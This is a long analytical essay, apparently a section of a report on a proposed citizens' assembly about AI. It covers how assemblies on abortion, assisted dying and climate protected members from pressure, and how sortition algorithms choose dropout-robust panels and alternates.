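Assembly members are easier to identify than voters in an online exercise, but organisers decide who learns their names, who may sit in the room and who talks to reporters. Most experience with these choices comes from assemblies on abortion, assisted dying and climate change, where many people had a reason to interfere.

### What members have faced

Five assemblies are the obvious places to look for pressure on members: the Irish assembly on abortion, the French conventions on climate and on the end of life, the Jersey citizens' jury on assisted dying, and the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change. There are two documented cases among them, one of which is an unproven allegation. Neither involved violence, online abuse or a government.

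Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired Ireland's assembly on abortion, told a parliamentary committee in 2017 that someone had alleged one case of lobbying inside the assembly, as Ó Cionnaith reported in *Citizens' assembly conclusions 'fair, balanced and neutral' says chair*. The allegation is unproven. Laffoy rejected claims that the organisers had misled members towards a liberal answer.

The other case comes from the French convention on the end of life, in which 184 randomly selected citizens met over nine weekends between December 2022 and April 2023. Four outside experts served as guarantors of its fairness. *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens’ Convention* (Reuchamps, Reber and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small minority of members approached media sceptical of such conventions and tried to undermine the process. The guarantors' official report in French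 (Collège des garants, 2023) adds that these members were often quick to complain that others got better treatment. The guarantors conclude that the procedures held. They deplore this behaviour but also take it as a sign that the lottery worked, since a fair sample of the country will include some people with little patience for pluralism.

Other evidence suggests that they did. According to testimony at the Assemblée nationale, only one of the 185 people who started the convention failed to finish it. One member from the quarter who opposed assisted dying thanked the organisers for giving her side half the space in the final report. Still, the guarantors do not say how many members were involved, what they did or what coverage came of it, and they were judging a process they had helped to supervise. A member who believes the organisers are steering a convention, and tells a newspaper so,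 could be a saboteur or a whistleblower, and an outsider can't tell which from the guarantors' account.

Pressure can also come from inside the assembly. Even if organisers keep every lobbyist out of the building, any of the 184 members chosen by lottery can tell a reporter what another member said at lunch.

Much of the hostility towards these assemblies was aimed at the institution or its proposals, and only indirectly at members. One example is *"Unrepresentative sham" of a Citizen's Assembly throws abortion referendum into dispute*, published by SPUC, a British anti-abortion group. In France the Observatoire des multinationales, a critic of corporate lobbying, published a satirical eight-step guide to reducing the climate convention's proposals to nothing. One step is to set friendly columnists on opponents without worrying about how violent their language becomes. Satire is poor evidence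 of what lobbyists did, but it suggests that they saw more to gain from influencing ministers and the press than the citizens.

Such a short list of cases does not show that members were free from pressure, because the people who write official accounts of an assembly usually want it to have gone well. The recorded reasons for leaving are also too broad to reveal much about intimidation. Newstalk's *Citizen Assembly meets this weekend* reported that 11 of the 99 Irish members had stepped down within a month, mostly for personal reasons. About ten members left the 2025 French convention on how children spend their time. Its guarantors, the Collège des garantes, attribute three departures to disagreement with the approach and the rest essentially to personal, family or professional reasons. "Family reasons" could include a man resigning because a phone call frightened his wife. Members who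 live under an authoritarian government may also put themselves in more danger by reporting a threat from the police, so a lack of reports is weakest as evidence of safety in the most dangerous places.

### What each protection prevents and costs

The simplest protection is to withhold members' names. A guide from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, advises organisers to name members only after the process has ended, and only if they consent. The guide is based on principles drawn from close to 300 assemblies. Withholding names protects members from harassment and unwanted reporters, and makes it harder for lobbyists to find and bribe them.

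Jersey's jury of 23 followed a similar rule. The organisers asked members to respect one another's anonymity and promised not to publish identifying details unless a member chose to be identified. The jury met online, so nobody could wait for members outside the building. However, the Jersey Assisted Dying Citizens' Jury's *Should assisted dying be permitted in Jersey* (2021) breaks the members down by birthplace, housing and opinion, among other things. In a group of 23, 8.7% means two people, so readers can work out that two jurors were born in Portugal and that two were firmly against assisted dying when they signed up. The figures cover one trait at a time and identify nobody by themselves, but on a small island they could help a neighbour who already suspected that someone was a juror. Withholding names also deprives an assembly of its best advocates, because members who can't say that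 they took part can't defend the result.

Private small groups let members think aloud without worrying that a clumsy first attempt will end up online. DemocracyNext recommends keeping these discussions private while publishing recordings of the experts' evidence. Protecting members is harder in plenary sessions, because the researchers, observers and journalists who attend may intimidate them. DemocracyNext suggests introducing the observers at the start and letting them explain why they are there. If organisers stream a plenary, they should keep the camera on the speakers, since members can be identified by face as well as by name. The drawback of private groups is that the public sees the evidence and the recommendations but not the discussion in between, where a biased facilitator could do the most harm.

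Rules on outside contact apply when someone has found a member anyway. DemocracyNext advises organisers to tell members what they may discuss while the assembly is running, and which approaches from lobbyists and journalists they should report. One reported approach may be innocent, but ten from the same company indicate a problem. A complete ban on contact would have drawbacks, as the French climate convention of 2019 and 2020 illustrates. Gaborit, Jeanpierre and Rozencwajg (2022) observed all its sessions and interviewed members, organisers and activists for *Les frontières négociées des assemblées citoyennes*. They describe conflicting demands on the convention, which had to look closed to outside influence for people to trust its deliberation, while its members needed outside allies for their proposals to carry any weight. The organisers encouraged the 150 members to take up their role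 in public during the long breaks between sessions. By the end, 70% of French people had heard of the convention, according to a poll commissioned by a climate network. A complete ban would have kept out some lobbyists, but it would probably also have prevented much of this public interest.

Giving interest groups an open way to address the assembly has fewer drawbacks. Before the first full weekend of Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, its chair visited the country's largest agricultural show to meet farm groups and invite them to speak. All the national farming associations then presented to the 99 members and answered their questions in plenary, according to the chair's own account, *Reflections from the Chair* (Ni Shuilleabhain, 2026). A group that has had a fair hearing has less need to approach members privately, though it may still do so.

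Contact among members also needs rules. Members of the 2025 French convention set up their own WhatsApp list, and the guarantors (the Collège des garantes) had to address the whole convention about it. The guarantors also had to speak about sensitive or disparaging remarks, including some about transgender identity and certain professions. The members took this well, but the guarantors recommend settling such rules at the beginning.

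A chair who deals with the media can draw attention away from members. Ni Shuilleabhain describes this as part of her job as a chair in Ireland. At her first meeting with interest groups, someone accused her of belonging to the "elite", which she had not expected because she came from a fairly modest rural background. Later she had to answer critics, some of them in state agencies, who questioned how the organisers had chosen the members and how much the members knew. The work went well beyond normal hours, took her away from her young children for many weekends, and was at times overwhelming. She would do the job the same way again, but thinks she should have asked her university for a lighter workload. This is one person's account, and we can't know how much of the criticism members would otherwise have faced.

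The French experience shows a limit to this protection. The chair of the end-of-life convention answered most media requests, but she had to stay neutral and so could not discuss the substance. Reporters who wanted opinions went to members, and always to the same ones, according to the Collège des garants. Press conferences with a balanced choice of members as spokespeople later corrected this. A prominent chair also gives critics a single target. In Ireland the prime minister nominates the chair, which critics can use to argue that the assembly is a government puppet.

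Independent guarantors give members someone to tell when organisers or other members put pressure on them. The guarantors of the end-of-life convention attended every session, received the organisers' emails, answered members' complaints and certified the votes. At the 2025 convention, the guarantors received 93 formal requests, mostly from members. Many were about issues such as voting methods and the scope of the question, but a member who has raised a small problem with a guarantor will probably find it easier to raise a serious one.

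The weak point of these safeguards is who appoints the overseers. In both French cases, the guarantors were appointed by the president of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the state advisory body that hosted the conventions. In Jersey, the minister who commissioned the jury also set up its four-person oversight panel. The 2025 guarantors also recommend that their successors start as soon as a government commissions a convention, so that they can watch the selection of members.

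Data minimisation means collecting and keeping as little personal information as possible, so that there is less to leak. *Guidelines for Local Organisers Part 1*, a manual for people who run local climate assemblies, warns that participants may face reprisals for their views. In its invented example, a 32-year-old former councillor from Newtown calls the mayor an idiot who is lining his own pockets. The organisers cut the insult, change "Newtown" to "Mid-Wales", give her age as 30–39 and replace the name of her campaign with a general description. They do this even if they doubt the mayor could identify her, because he might guess wrong and punish someone else.

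But keeping fewer records limits what the organisers can prove afterwards. If they destroy the list of members who left, nobody can check whether those members had anything in common. Anthropic's exercise had a version of this problem when the researchers left demographic information out of their analysis. A reasonable compromise is to store names and answers separately, and to destroy the link between them on an announced date, once the checks are complete.

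The last protection is support that continues after the assembly closes. Members may need it most then, because the recommendations have just become news and the staff are moving on to other work. In Jersey, the mental health charity Mind Jersey staffed a separate online room during sessions, ended each session with an exercise to help members unwind, and offered follow-up support outside the sessions. The French end-of-life convention had several psychologists available throughout.

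The French guarantors, the Collège des garants, found that conflicts became more frequent when former members formed an association, where they no longer had facilitators or procedures. The Collège wants members' work to have a definite end, partly because sortition is meant to prevent anyone from holding on to power. Organisers can respect that and still support former members individually, for instance by paying for legal advice or for help removing a home address from the internet. However, the project's budget has usually run out by then.

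### Should the public know who the members are?

Keeping members' names secret protects them, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a bribe or a biased recruiter. Ireland has experienced both sides of this problem, because the Citizens' Assembly (2017) listed its members by name and county for the meetings on abortion in early 2017.

One member's seat became controversial at the first meeting. The Pro Life Campaign had noticed a well-known pro-choice campaigner tweeting about his membership and his plans to politicise the assembly, according to The Irish Catholic's *Inclusion of abortion campaigner on Citizens’ Assembly criticised*. A member, presumably the same man, told Laffoy at that meeting that he belonged to a pro-choice group, and the organisers replaced him, as The Irish Times reported in *Citizens’ Assembly member replaced over role with pro-choice group*. Screening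 had already failed, since recruits had to confirm that they had no advocacy role in the issues under discussion. Openness helped in this case because his opponents could recognise him, but they did so from his own tweets, and a member who talks publicly can reveal his identity whatever the rules.

A recruitment problem came to light in February 2018. The polling company RED C was supposed to find members by knocking on doors, but one of its recruiters had found seven replacements through friends and family and contacted them by phone. All seven voted at a weekend meeting on how Ireland holds referendums. According to the Citizens' Assembly (2018), its own staff discovered this through a random check of recruitment. Laffoy removed the seven and ruled that the majority view on four questions could no longer be determined.

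Seven votes can change the result in a group of that size. Suppose all 99 members vote on a yes-or-no question and 53 (53.5%) say yes. If the seven improper members were all among the 53, removing them leaves a tie at 46 to 46. Any majority up to that size is therefore in doubt, and two of the four results that Laffoy withdrew were majorities of 52% and 51%. The political damage went beyond the withdrawn results. The seven had taken no part in the work on abortion, which had finished months earlier, but a shouting match over their recruitment still broke out in parliament, according to TheJournal.ie's *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism*.

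Publishing names would probably not have exposed that recruiter, because a stranger who reads a name and a county cannot tell whose friend the person is. The staff found out by comparing what the recruiter had done with what he or she was supposed to do. An auditor with access to the records is therefore more useful than a public list for detecting biased recruitment. The list is better for detecting hidden affiliations, because someone will recognise the name.

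American juries offer the closest comparison, since jurors, like assembly members, are ordinary people picked from the public. In August 2023 a grand jury in Fulton County, Georgia, indicted Donald Trump, and the jurors' names became public. Within days, users of far-right message boards were threatening the jurors and trying to find their addresses, as Kaplan (2023) showed in *Far-right message boards target the Georgia Trump indictment grand jurors*. Paula Hannaford-Agor, who works on how to support jurors in high-profile cases, told WAER (2023) that this danger "was not on my radar screen". Holewa, whom the station also interviewed, worried that courts would find it harder to fill juries and wanted every state to allow anonymous jurors.

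As a compromise, a 2021 Oregon law hides jurors' names from the public but gives them to the parties in the case. Both sides can then check jurors for conflicts of interest, while strangers online have no names to search for.

| Arrangement | Who learns the names | Who could spot an improper member |
|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly on abortion | Everyone | Press, campaigners and acquaintances |
| DemocracyNext's advice | The public, after the end and with consent | The organisers at first; outsiders once the votes are over |
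| Oregon's law on jurors | The parties to the case | Either side, during the trial |

The Georgia case shows how quickly threats can follow publication, but not how often they do, because juries that nobody threatens don't make the news. It also can't show whether anonymous jurors decide differently. Experiments with mock juries can test that by telling some jurors at random that their names will stay secret and comparing the verdicts. But even a clear effect on convictions would carry over only loosely to an assembly, which has no defendant. The lesson about safety applies, if anything, more strongly to an assembly, because the law compels jurors to serve, while an assembly member who sees his address online can stop coming.

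Keeping assembly members' names secret can make undetected bribery more or less likely, depending on who is offering the bribe. Suppose that when names are public, there is a 20% chance that someone bribes a member and a 50% chance that an outsider notices. The risk of an undetected bribe is then 10%. Suppose that secrecy lowers the chance of a bribe to 5%, because most people can't find a member, and the chance of discovery to 10%. The risk falls to 4.5% (0.05 × 0.9), so secrecy is the better choice. But an intelligence service can find the names anyway, so its chance of bribing someone stays at 20% and the risk of an undetected bribe rises to 18% (0.2 × 0.9). These figures are invented, but the reversal does not depend on their exact values. Secrecy helps protect members from people on message boards and ordinary lobbyists, but when a capable state is involved, it mainly keeps the public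 from seeing what the state has done, unless an auditor is checking.

### An assembly with members from free and repressive countries

Landemore and Tang's proposed assembly on the pace of AI would face both kinds of attacker at once. The nearest precedent is the Global Assembly, in which 100 people from around the world spent 68 hours over 11 weeks on the climate crisis (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues' 2023 evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*). According to the summary of Lucas Veloso's dissertation research in *Stories of transformation and vulnerabilities*, the Global Assembly's design unintentionally made some members more vulnerable than others. An assembly on AI should therefore design its protections around the member with the most to lose.

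The organisers should keep every member's name secret, wherever the member lives. If only the members from repressive countries were anonymous, their anonymity would single them out. The organisers should also publish the panel's make-up by region, not by country, since a government that knows it has exactly one citizen on the panel has only one person to find. Members from free countries will want to speak about their experience afterwards, and it would be hard to forbid them. But each one who does so makes the members who are still anonymous easier to identify, so the organisers should explain this and ask them to wait.

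Small groups need more care in an international assembly than in a county one. A member may be reporting to his government, perhaps because it has threatened his family, and the person most at risk from him is a compatriot at the same table, so organisers should mix nationalities within groups where they can. This costs more in interpretation, and the interpreters, who hear everything, must be people whom no member's government can easily pressure. No member should appear on a livestream.

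Local partners create a similar difficulty. The Global Assembly relied on community hosts, which its *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* defines as trusted local organisations such as libraries, youth centres and faith groups. A good host can reassure someone who would not answer a letter from abroad. But the host also knows who took part, and local police can still pressure it after the assembly ends. In repressive countries, the organisers would do better to contact members directly, even though fewer people will accept.

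Members usually have to report outside contact, but this should be voluntary for those at risk, because a written record of a visit from the security services could endanger them. They should be able to tell a guarantor in conversation. Several bodies that distrust one another should appoint the guarantors, rather than an AI company or any one government, and the guarantors should start work before the lottery. They would inspect the identity records in one secure place and take no copies away. Two chairs from different countries could share the public role, much as Scotland's assemblies have had two convenors.

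Oregon's compromise would not work for an assembly on AI, because the parties with the greatest stake in the decision include governments that some members have reason to fear. Giving those governments the names would expose members to the pressure that withholding names is meant to prevent. Without the names, the parties would have to rely on the guarantors, so the assembly would be less credible to rivals who distrust each other than Landemore and Tang need it to be. That loss is serious, but giving a government a list of the citizens who might have voted against it would be worse.

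These protections will not be enough for some people. It is hard to hide 68 hours of work from an employer or a talkative relative, and harder still to hide it from a government that monitors the telephone network. Exiles can't simply take their place, because they differ from the people who stayed, and some governments threaten their critics abroad or the relatives they left behind. Where organisers can't make participation reasonably safe, they should not recruit members, and the final report should state that the assembly does not represent that country.

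## Choosing panels and alternates that withstand dropout

Secrecy and support can reduce dropout from an assembly, but some members will still leave. Organisers can prepare for this when they draw the panel, by choosing one that can lose a few people without becoming unrepresentative and by keeping alternates ready. Computer scientists have worked out how to do both for ordinary dropout, caused by things like sick children and night shifts. Threats are harder to plan for because one threat can drive out a whole group.

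### Who drops out

Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, compared dropout across 25 assemblies, 22 in Canada and three in the United States. Dropout was disproportionately high among young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, and people with unsettled housing or little schooling. The pattern was much the same in both countries, although a different organisation ran the assemblies in each. Assos and colleagues think dropout has ordinary causes, such as falling ill, losing a babysitter or getting called in to work, and that people with less money find it harder to attend despite such problems.

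Many members drop out before attending a session. Months often pass between the lottery and the first one, and some people never turn up, as seems to have happened with eight of the 40 in Snohomish County. According to its *Selection of Members*, Ireland's 99-member Citizens' Assembly, which considered abortion and then other topics, replaced 53 members in about fifteen months, including 20 who had agreed to serve but never attended a meeting. Most of those who withdrew did so for personal reasons, such as illness or a new job.

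Organisers have some influence over whether people accept invitations and stay. In a 2020 report for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė name the commitment of public decision makers as one of the key reasons people do. People are more willing to give up their weekends if they expect someone to act on the result. Clear communication about the purpose, the time required and the official response also helps. The report doesn't compare dropout rates with and without such a commitment, so the size of the effect is unknown, and governments that make firm promises may also run better assemblies in other ways. Still, an AI developer that wants members to stay for five weeks would do well to tell them beforehand what it will do with their recommendations, though this matters much less in a short online survey.

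Payment probably helps limit dropout too, though the evidence is about recruitment. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite work suggesting that payment brings in young people and people on low incomes, who otherwise tend not to take part. Organisers paid members or covered their costs in 57% of the 172 processes for which the OECD had data.

### How one missing group breaks a quota

A quota sets a minimum and maximum number of panel members from each group. Assos and colleagues give the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin, where 42% of voters are Democrats, 42% Republicans and 16% undecided. The quotas might require 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. A separate quota might require 30 to 36 people with a college degree, and others would cover age, sex and race.

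Each member counts towards several quotas, so a single departure can open several gaps. Suppose a panel has only just enough young people, renters and people without a degree. If a 22-year-old renter without a degree leaves, the panel falls short on all three. Replacing them with a 23-year-old homeowner with a degree would fix only the age quota. If every member under 25 leaves, the organisers can't repair the panel without new people, even if it still has the right numbers of women, graduates and residents of each district.

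Quotas on single traits can also miss the loss of a group that combines several traits. Threats against young immigrant women could drive them all out while the totals for age, sex and birthplace each stayed within their limits. Organisers can't solve this by setting a quota for every combination, because six traits with three possible values each already make more than 700 groups, far more than a panel has seats (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026, *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*).

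Organisers now deal with dropout mostly by rule of thumb. Some select an entire duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others add extra people from groups they expect to lose. A full duplicate is expensive, and a smaller copy can miss the groups that most need alternates. With 10 alternates for a panel of 40, every quota shrinks to a quarter of its size, so a group with two seats would be allotted half an alternate and may get none.

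### Choosing alternates by simulation

Assos and colleagues replace the rule of thumb with a calculation. The organisers have a panel, a pool of volunteers the lottery did not pick, and enough money for a limited number of alternates. They must choose the alternates before they know who will drop out.

The first step is to estimate each member's probability of dropping out. Assos and colleagues fit a model to records of past assemblies. The model multiplies a baseline rate by one factor for each of the member's traits, such as age group or type of housing.

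The second step is to simulate departures. The computer decides at random whether each member leaves, separately and according to that member's dropout probability, and the members who leave form one dropout set. A panel of 40 has 2⁴⁰ possible dropout sets, more than a trillion, which is too many to check. Assos and colleagues draw 300 instead. They prove that the number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of alternates but only with the logarithm of the size of the pool, so a large pool requires few extra draws.

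The last step is to find the alternates who would repair those 300 damaged panels best on average. In symbols, the organisers choose the set A of alternates that minimises

Σ Pr(D) × min loss(K − D + R).

K is the original panel, D is a set of members who drop out, and R is the group of alternates who replace them. The sum runs over all dropout sets, each weighted by its probability, Pr(D). For each set, the organisers pick the R from A that does the least harm to the quotas, with no more replacements than dropouts. The 300 simulated sets approximate the full sum, and standard optimisation software searches for the best A.

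The software considers the alternates together, which matters because choosing them one at a time can leave quotas unmet. Suppose a young graduate and an older non-graduate leave, and the pool contains only young non-graduates and older graduates. Choosing one of each would restore the age and education quotas. But an organiser who looks for the closest match to each departing member in turn will find every candidate equally close, since each matches on only one trait, and may choose two young non-graduates.

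The result also depends on how the organisers measure loss. The binary loss is 0 if the repaired panel meets every quota and 1 if it misses any. The linear loss takes the number of people each group has below its lower limit or above its upper limit, divides it by the upper limit, and adds up the results across groups. A group that should have exactly eight members but has six adds 2/8, or 0.25.

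An example adapted from one of the proofs by Assos and colleagues shows why the choice of loss matters. A panel of 40 must have exactly 20 members from the north and 20 from the south. Northerners never drop out, and each southerner has a 10% chance of doing so, but the organisers have the two estimates the wrong way round, so they choose 20 northern alternates, who can't fill southern seats. The panel fails its quotas if even one southerner leaves, which happens 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), so the expected binary loss is 0.88. But on average only two of the 20 southern seats are empty, so the expected linear loss is 0.1. With a large enough panel, even a tiny error in the estimates can push the expected binary loss close to 1.

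For the linear loss, Assos and colleagues prove that with high probability the errors add at most 2γ|FV| + ε to the loss. Here γ is the largest error in any member's estimated probability, |FV| is the number of groups with a quota, and ε is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. The proof covers a slightly easier version of the problem, in which replacements may outnumber departures. The damage therefore grows at most in proportion to the estimation error.

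The bound is a weak practical guarantee. The three American assemblies had 23 groups in common, so an error of ten percentage points could add up to 4.6 to the loss. In one of the three, the largest possible loss in the simulations was 2.9, so the bound rules out nothing there. The method did much better in practice than the bound guarantees. When Assos and colleagues deliberately corrupted the estimates, treating all members as equally likely to leave became the better choice only once the errors reached about 40 percentage points in one assembly and more than 60 in another.

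Assos and colleagues also tested the method on the actual dropouts from the three American assemblies, estimating the dropout probabilities for each assembly using data from the other two. The full method did best in only one assembly. In the other two, a version that gave everyone the same probability of dropping out did best, though only one person had left one of these assemblies, so there was little to repair. The predicted number of dropouts from each group was close to the actual number only in the assembly where the full method did best, and was far off in the other two.

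Part of the problem was that organisers had recorded traits so inconsistently that Assos and colleagues could not use most of the 25 assemblies to estimate probabilities. The records also left out factors that organisers believe matter, such as how far a member lives from the venue, and problems such as invitations that went to spam. The estimates would probably improve if organisers recorded the same things each time.

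Assos and colleagues then simulated departures from known probabilities to test the method with good estimates. With half as many alternates as panel members, it matched the best possible result, in which the organisers see who has left and then choose replacements from the whole pool. A panel of 40 would therefore need about 20 alternates. This test favours the method, since real organisers never know the true probabilities. But the version that assumes equal probabilities also clearly beat both rules of thumb, and it needs no historical data. An assembly on AI has hardly any predecessors to learn from, so that version is probably the sensible place to start.

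### When members leave together

The simulation treats each member's dropout as independent, so one member's departure makes no one else's more likely. Assos and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that members come from a large population and are unlikely to know one another before the panel meets. The assumption is reasonable for dropout caused by illness or childcare, but not for dropout caused by threats, because a single threat can frighten everyone who shares the target's religion or opinion, and people who only witness abuse sometimes leave too. The justification also no longer holds once members have met.

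Suppose a group has eight seats and each member has a 10% chance of leaving. If members leave independently, the chance of losing at least four is about 0.5%. If they leave only when a single threat drives out all eight, the chance is 10%. The average loss is 0.8 members in both cases, so an organiser who knows only the group's average dropout rate can't tell which case applies.

Alternates help much less when members leave together. If the eight members leave independently, two alternates from the same group are enough 96% of the time, and on average only 0.04 seats stay empty. If all eight leave together, six seats stay empty even with both alternates, so the average is 0.6, about fourteen times as high. It would be higher still if the alternates stayed at home, which they might reasonably do because they belong to the group that was just threatened.

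The method of Assos and colleagues could be adapted to this, because the optimisation works with any list of dropout sets. Organisers could remove all eight members in 30 of the 300 simulations, which would give alternates from that group more value in the optimisation. But they would have to guess which group an attacker would choose and how likely an attack was, and the few recorded cases of pressure on assembly members are no basis for either guess.

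Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, avoid the guess by planning for the worst case. They treat selection as a minimax game between an organiser, who chooses a panel K to keep the loss low, and an imaginary adversary, who chooses the pattern of dropout δ that makes it as high as possible. The organiser looks for the panel with the smallest worst-case loss:

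min over K of max over δ of E[loss(K − D)],

where E is the average over the dropout sets D that the pattern δ produces. The loss is the deviation from whichever quota comes off worst, again as a share of its upper limit, and the size of the panel counts as one of the quotas. Unlike Assos and colleagues' main method, this one uses no alternates. The panel itself has to be robust, usually by starting out a little too large.

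Gambhir and colleagues limit the adversary's power, because an unlimited adversary could make everyone drop out. It can move each person's dropout probability from the organisers' estimate by at most γ, which they call the robustness radius. With an estimate of 10% and a radius of 0.15, the true probability can be anything from 0 to 25%. The expected number of dropouts across the whole pool must also stay as estimated. Within these limits, the adversary can make any combination of people leave together. Even with a radius of zero, it could turn the eight separate 10% risks into a single 10% risk of losing all eight.

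The computer finds the panel by playing the game many times. It starts by giving everyone in the pool a fraction of a place on the panel. In each round, it adjusts the fractions slightly to reduce the damage from the adversary's last move, then works out the adversary's most damaging reply. The fractions averaged over all rounds approach the best possible answer, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the maximum error. A lottery then selects people using these averages, so someone with an average of 0.3 has a 30% chance of selection.

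This makes it easy to keep the lottery fair. Organisers can set a lowest and a highest chance of selection, α and β, and the computer keeps everyone's chance between them. The method of Assos and colleagues has no such limits. When Gambhir and colleagues used it to choose whole panels, it gave some people in every pool a guaranteed seat and others no chance. But making chances more equal also makes quota violations larger. Moving from nearly equal chances to no limits reduced the loss by 0.3 to 0.8, which means the worst quota violation shrank by 30% to 80% of that quota's upper limit.

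Gambhir and colleagues tested both methods on data from six Australian assemblies, with pools of 125 to 518 people. The average estimated dropout probability ranged from 12% to 21%. They then tested each method's panel against the adversary's most damaging response within a radius of 0.15. The table gives the expected panel size after dropout.

| Assembly | Target size | Gambhir and colleagues | Assos and colleagues (adapted to choose whole panels) |
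|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| 2 | 52 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 41 | 40.5 | 45.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 47 | 49.9 | 56.7 |
| 6 | 49 | 62.8 | 67.8 |

The new method came closer to the target panel size in five of the six assemblies. In the first assembly it left the panel more than four people short, and in the sixth both methods produced a far too large panel because they sacrificed size to meet other quotas. The results on those other quotas were less clear. The panel of fractions beat the older method when the estimates were bad enough, but some of the advantage disappeared when the lottery rounded the fractions to whole people, especially where quotas were small or tight.

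The experiments also tested how cautious organisers should be. The best panels came from a radius that matched the true size of the errors. When the two differed, too much caution usually produced worse panels than too little, presumably because an organiser who prepares for severe dropout adds extra members of vulnerable groups, and most of them then turn up.

However, none of these experiments included members who leave together. Gambhir and colleagues proved that a computer can find the adversary's best reply efficiently, but they found the procedure impractical to run. They instead used a weaker adversary that could change each person's probability of dropping out, with people still dropping out independently. The protection against coordinated departures has therefore been shown only in theory. The finding about caution also concerns only errors in individual estimates, so it is little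 help in deciding whether to prepare for a coordinated threat. In the eight-seat example, ignoring such a threat makes the loss of half the group look twenty times less likely than it is, so too little caution could be the worse mistake.

Organisers can use both a robust panel and alternates. Gambhir and colleagues note that alternates are in one sense more powerful, because organisers can decide which ones to use after seeing who dropped out.

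### People who cheat their way onto a panel

All these methods rely on what volunteers report about themselves, and someone who badly wants a seat can lie. Suppose the organisers must draw 40 members, four of them under 25, from a pool of 400 that includes only five people that young. Each of the five has an 80% chance of selection, while everyone else has about 9%. A 27-year-old who claims to be 24 raises his chance from 9% to 67%, since six people now compete for the four seats. If he is selected, a young person loses a seat, but the panel still appears to meet its age quota in the organisers' figures.

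How much volunteers can gain by lying about their traits depends on the lottery's selection rule. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) compares several such rules. Leximin makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This helps people with common traits, but it doesn't limit the highest chances, so a volunteer who guesses which combination of traits the panel needs can guarantee himself a seat by claiming to have it. Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible, which leaves liars little to gain but often gives many honest volunteers no chance of selection.

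Their own rule, Goldilocks, aims to keep the highest chance of selection down and the lowest chance up. It minimises the highest chance divided by the average, plus the average divided by the lowest. If the average is 10%, a lottery with chances from 5% to 80% scores 8 + 2 = 10, while one with chances from 2.5% to 40% gets a better score of 4 + 4 = 8. In seven of nine real datasets, Goldilocks came within 10% of both the smallest achievable highest chance and the largest achievable lowest chance.

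Baharav and Flanigan also consider liars who work together. If c people in a pool of n misreport their traits, they can raise any one member's chance of selection under Goldilocks by an amount proportional to √c/n. Quadrupling the number of liars therefore doubles the gain, while doubling the pool halves it. This bound holds only if every combination of traits in the pool is common enough. That condition fails in the example with five young people, and no lottery can help there because the quota itself gives a scarce group a high chance of selection. The organisers' best remedy is to send more letters to enlarge the pool.

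An attacker could also exploit the way alternates are chosen. Assos and colleagues warn that their method, which picks alternates by a fixed calculation rather than a lottery, could make the whole selection easier to manipulate. An attacker who worked out which traits the calculation favoured could get an accomplice onto the list and then frighten a member into leaving. No case of this is on record, and it would take an unusually patient attacker, but organisers could make it harder by drawing at random from several equally good sets of alternates.

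Organisers can cheat too, so some publish a numbered list of possible panels, usually 1,000, with the names removed. Volunteers can count how many of these panels include them to learn their exact chance of selection, and the organisers then draw the winning number in public. This shows that the final draw was fair, but not that the people in the pool got there honestly.

Ireland's assembly had that problem in January 2018. Of the 13 people who had joined since the previous session, seven were replacements whom a recruiter had found through friends and family. According to the Citizens' Assembly, the rules already barred recruiters from accepting people who applied to join and from recruiting friends or relatives together. The call centre of the polling company, RED C, also phoned recruits to check that they had been recruited properly. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that RED C apologised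 and suspended the recruiter. The company's audit concluded that the incident was isolated.

The assembly's statement does not allege that anyone wanted to influence the vote, and a recruiter with quotas to fill over Christmas may just have taken a short cut. But recruiters are most tempted to take short cuts when they have to replace members in a hurry. The assembly had started in 2016 with 99 substitutes, one for every seat, and it still had to find new people 14 months later. A list of alternates goes out of date as people move, change jobs or lose interest, so organisers should check late replacements at least as carefully as the original panel. This time the seats stayed empty, and the Citizens' Assembly's *April 2018 Members List* (2018) has 91 names.

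### What a replacement cannot restore

An alternate who joins halfway through has missed the experts' evidence and the other members' questions about it. Laffoy, who chaired the Irish assembly, faced this problem in 2017, when four members withdrew after the February meeting on abortion. She decided not to replace them because the members had already considered so much complex material and only two weekends remained. The assembly went into its April vote with 95 members due to attend.

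A panel of 99 can lose four people without much harm, but a panel of 40 that loses eight faces a harder choice. Threats are also likely to come late, once outsiders know who the members are or which way they lean, and by then alternates who came only for the first day will have gone home. Organisers could pay alternates to sit through all the learning sessions. At Snohomish County's rate of $500 a member, 20 alternates would cost $10,000, plus childcare. Some alternates would drop out too, but the method of Assos and colleagues can account for that, and it still beat the rules of thumb in their simulations.

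Even well-prepared alternates may not restore the balance of opinion. Suppose a panel of 40 is evenly split on whether a chatbot should take sides on immigration, and threats drive out eight of the 20 members who think it should. The organisers replace them with eight people of the same age, sex, education and district, who are also evenly split on the question. The panel again meets every quota, but it is now 24 to 16 against the chatbot taking sides. If alternates who hold the threatened opinion are too afraid to come, and all eight seats go to people from the other side, the split becomes 28 to 12.

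Organisers can also set quotas for opinions, as some assemblies have done. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that the organisers of Toronto's 2019 climate panel asked volunteers how far they agreed that everyone, including themselves, needed to reduce their emissions. Climate Assembly UK balanced its members by how concerned they were about climate change, while the French climate convention used only demographic quotas. Opinion quotas let critics accuse organisers of choosing members to get the result the organisers want. It is also unclear whether each opinion should get an equal number of seats or seats in proportion to its share of the population.

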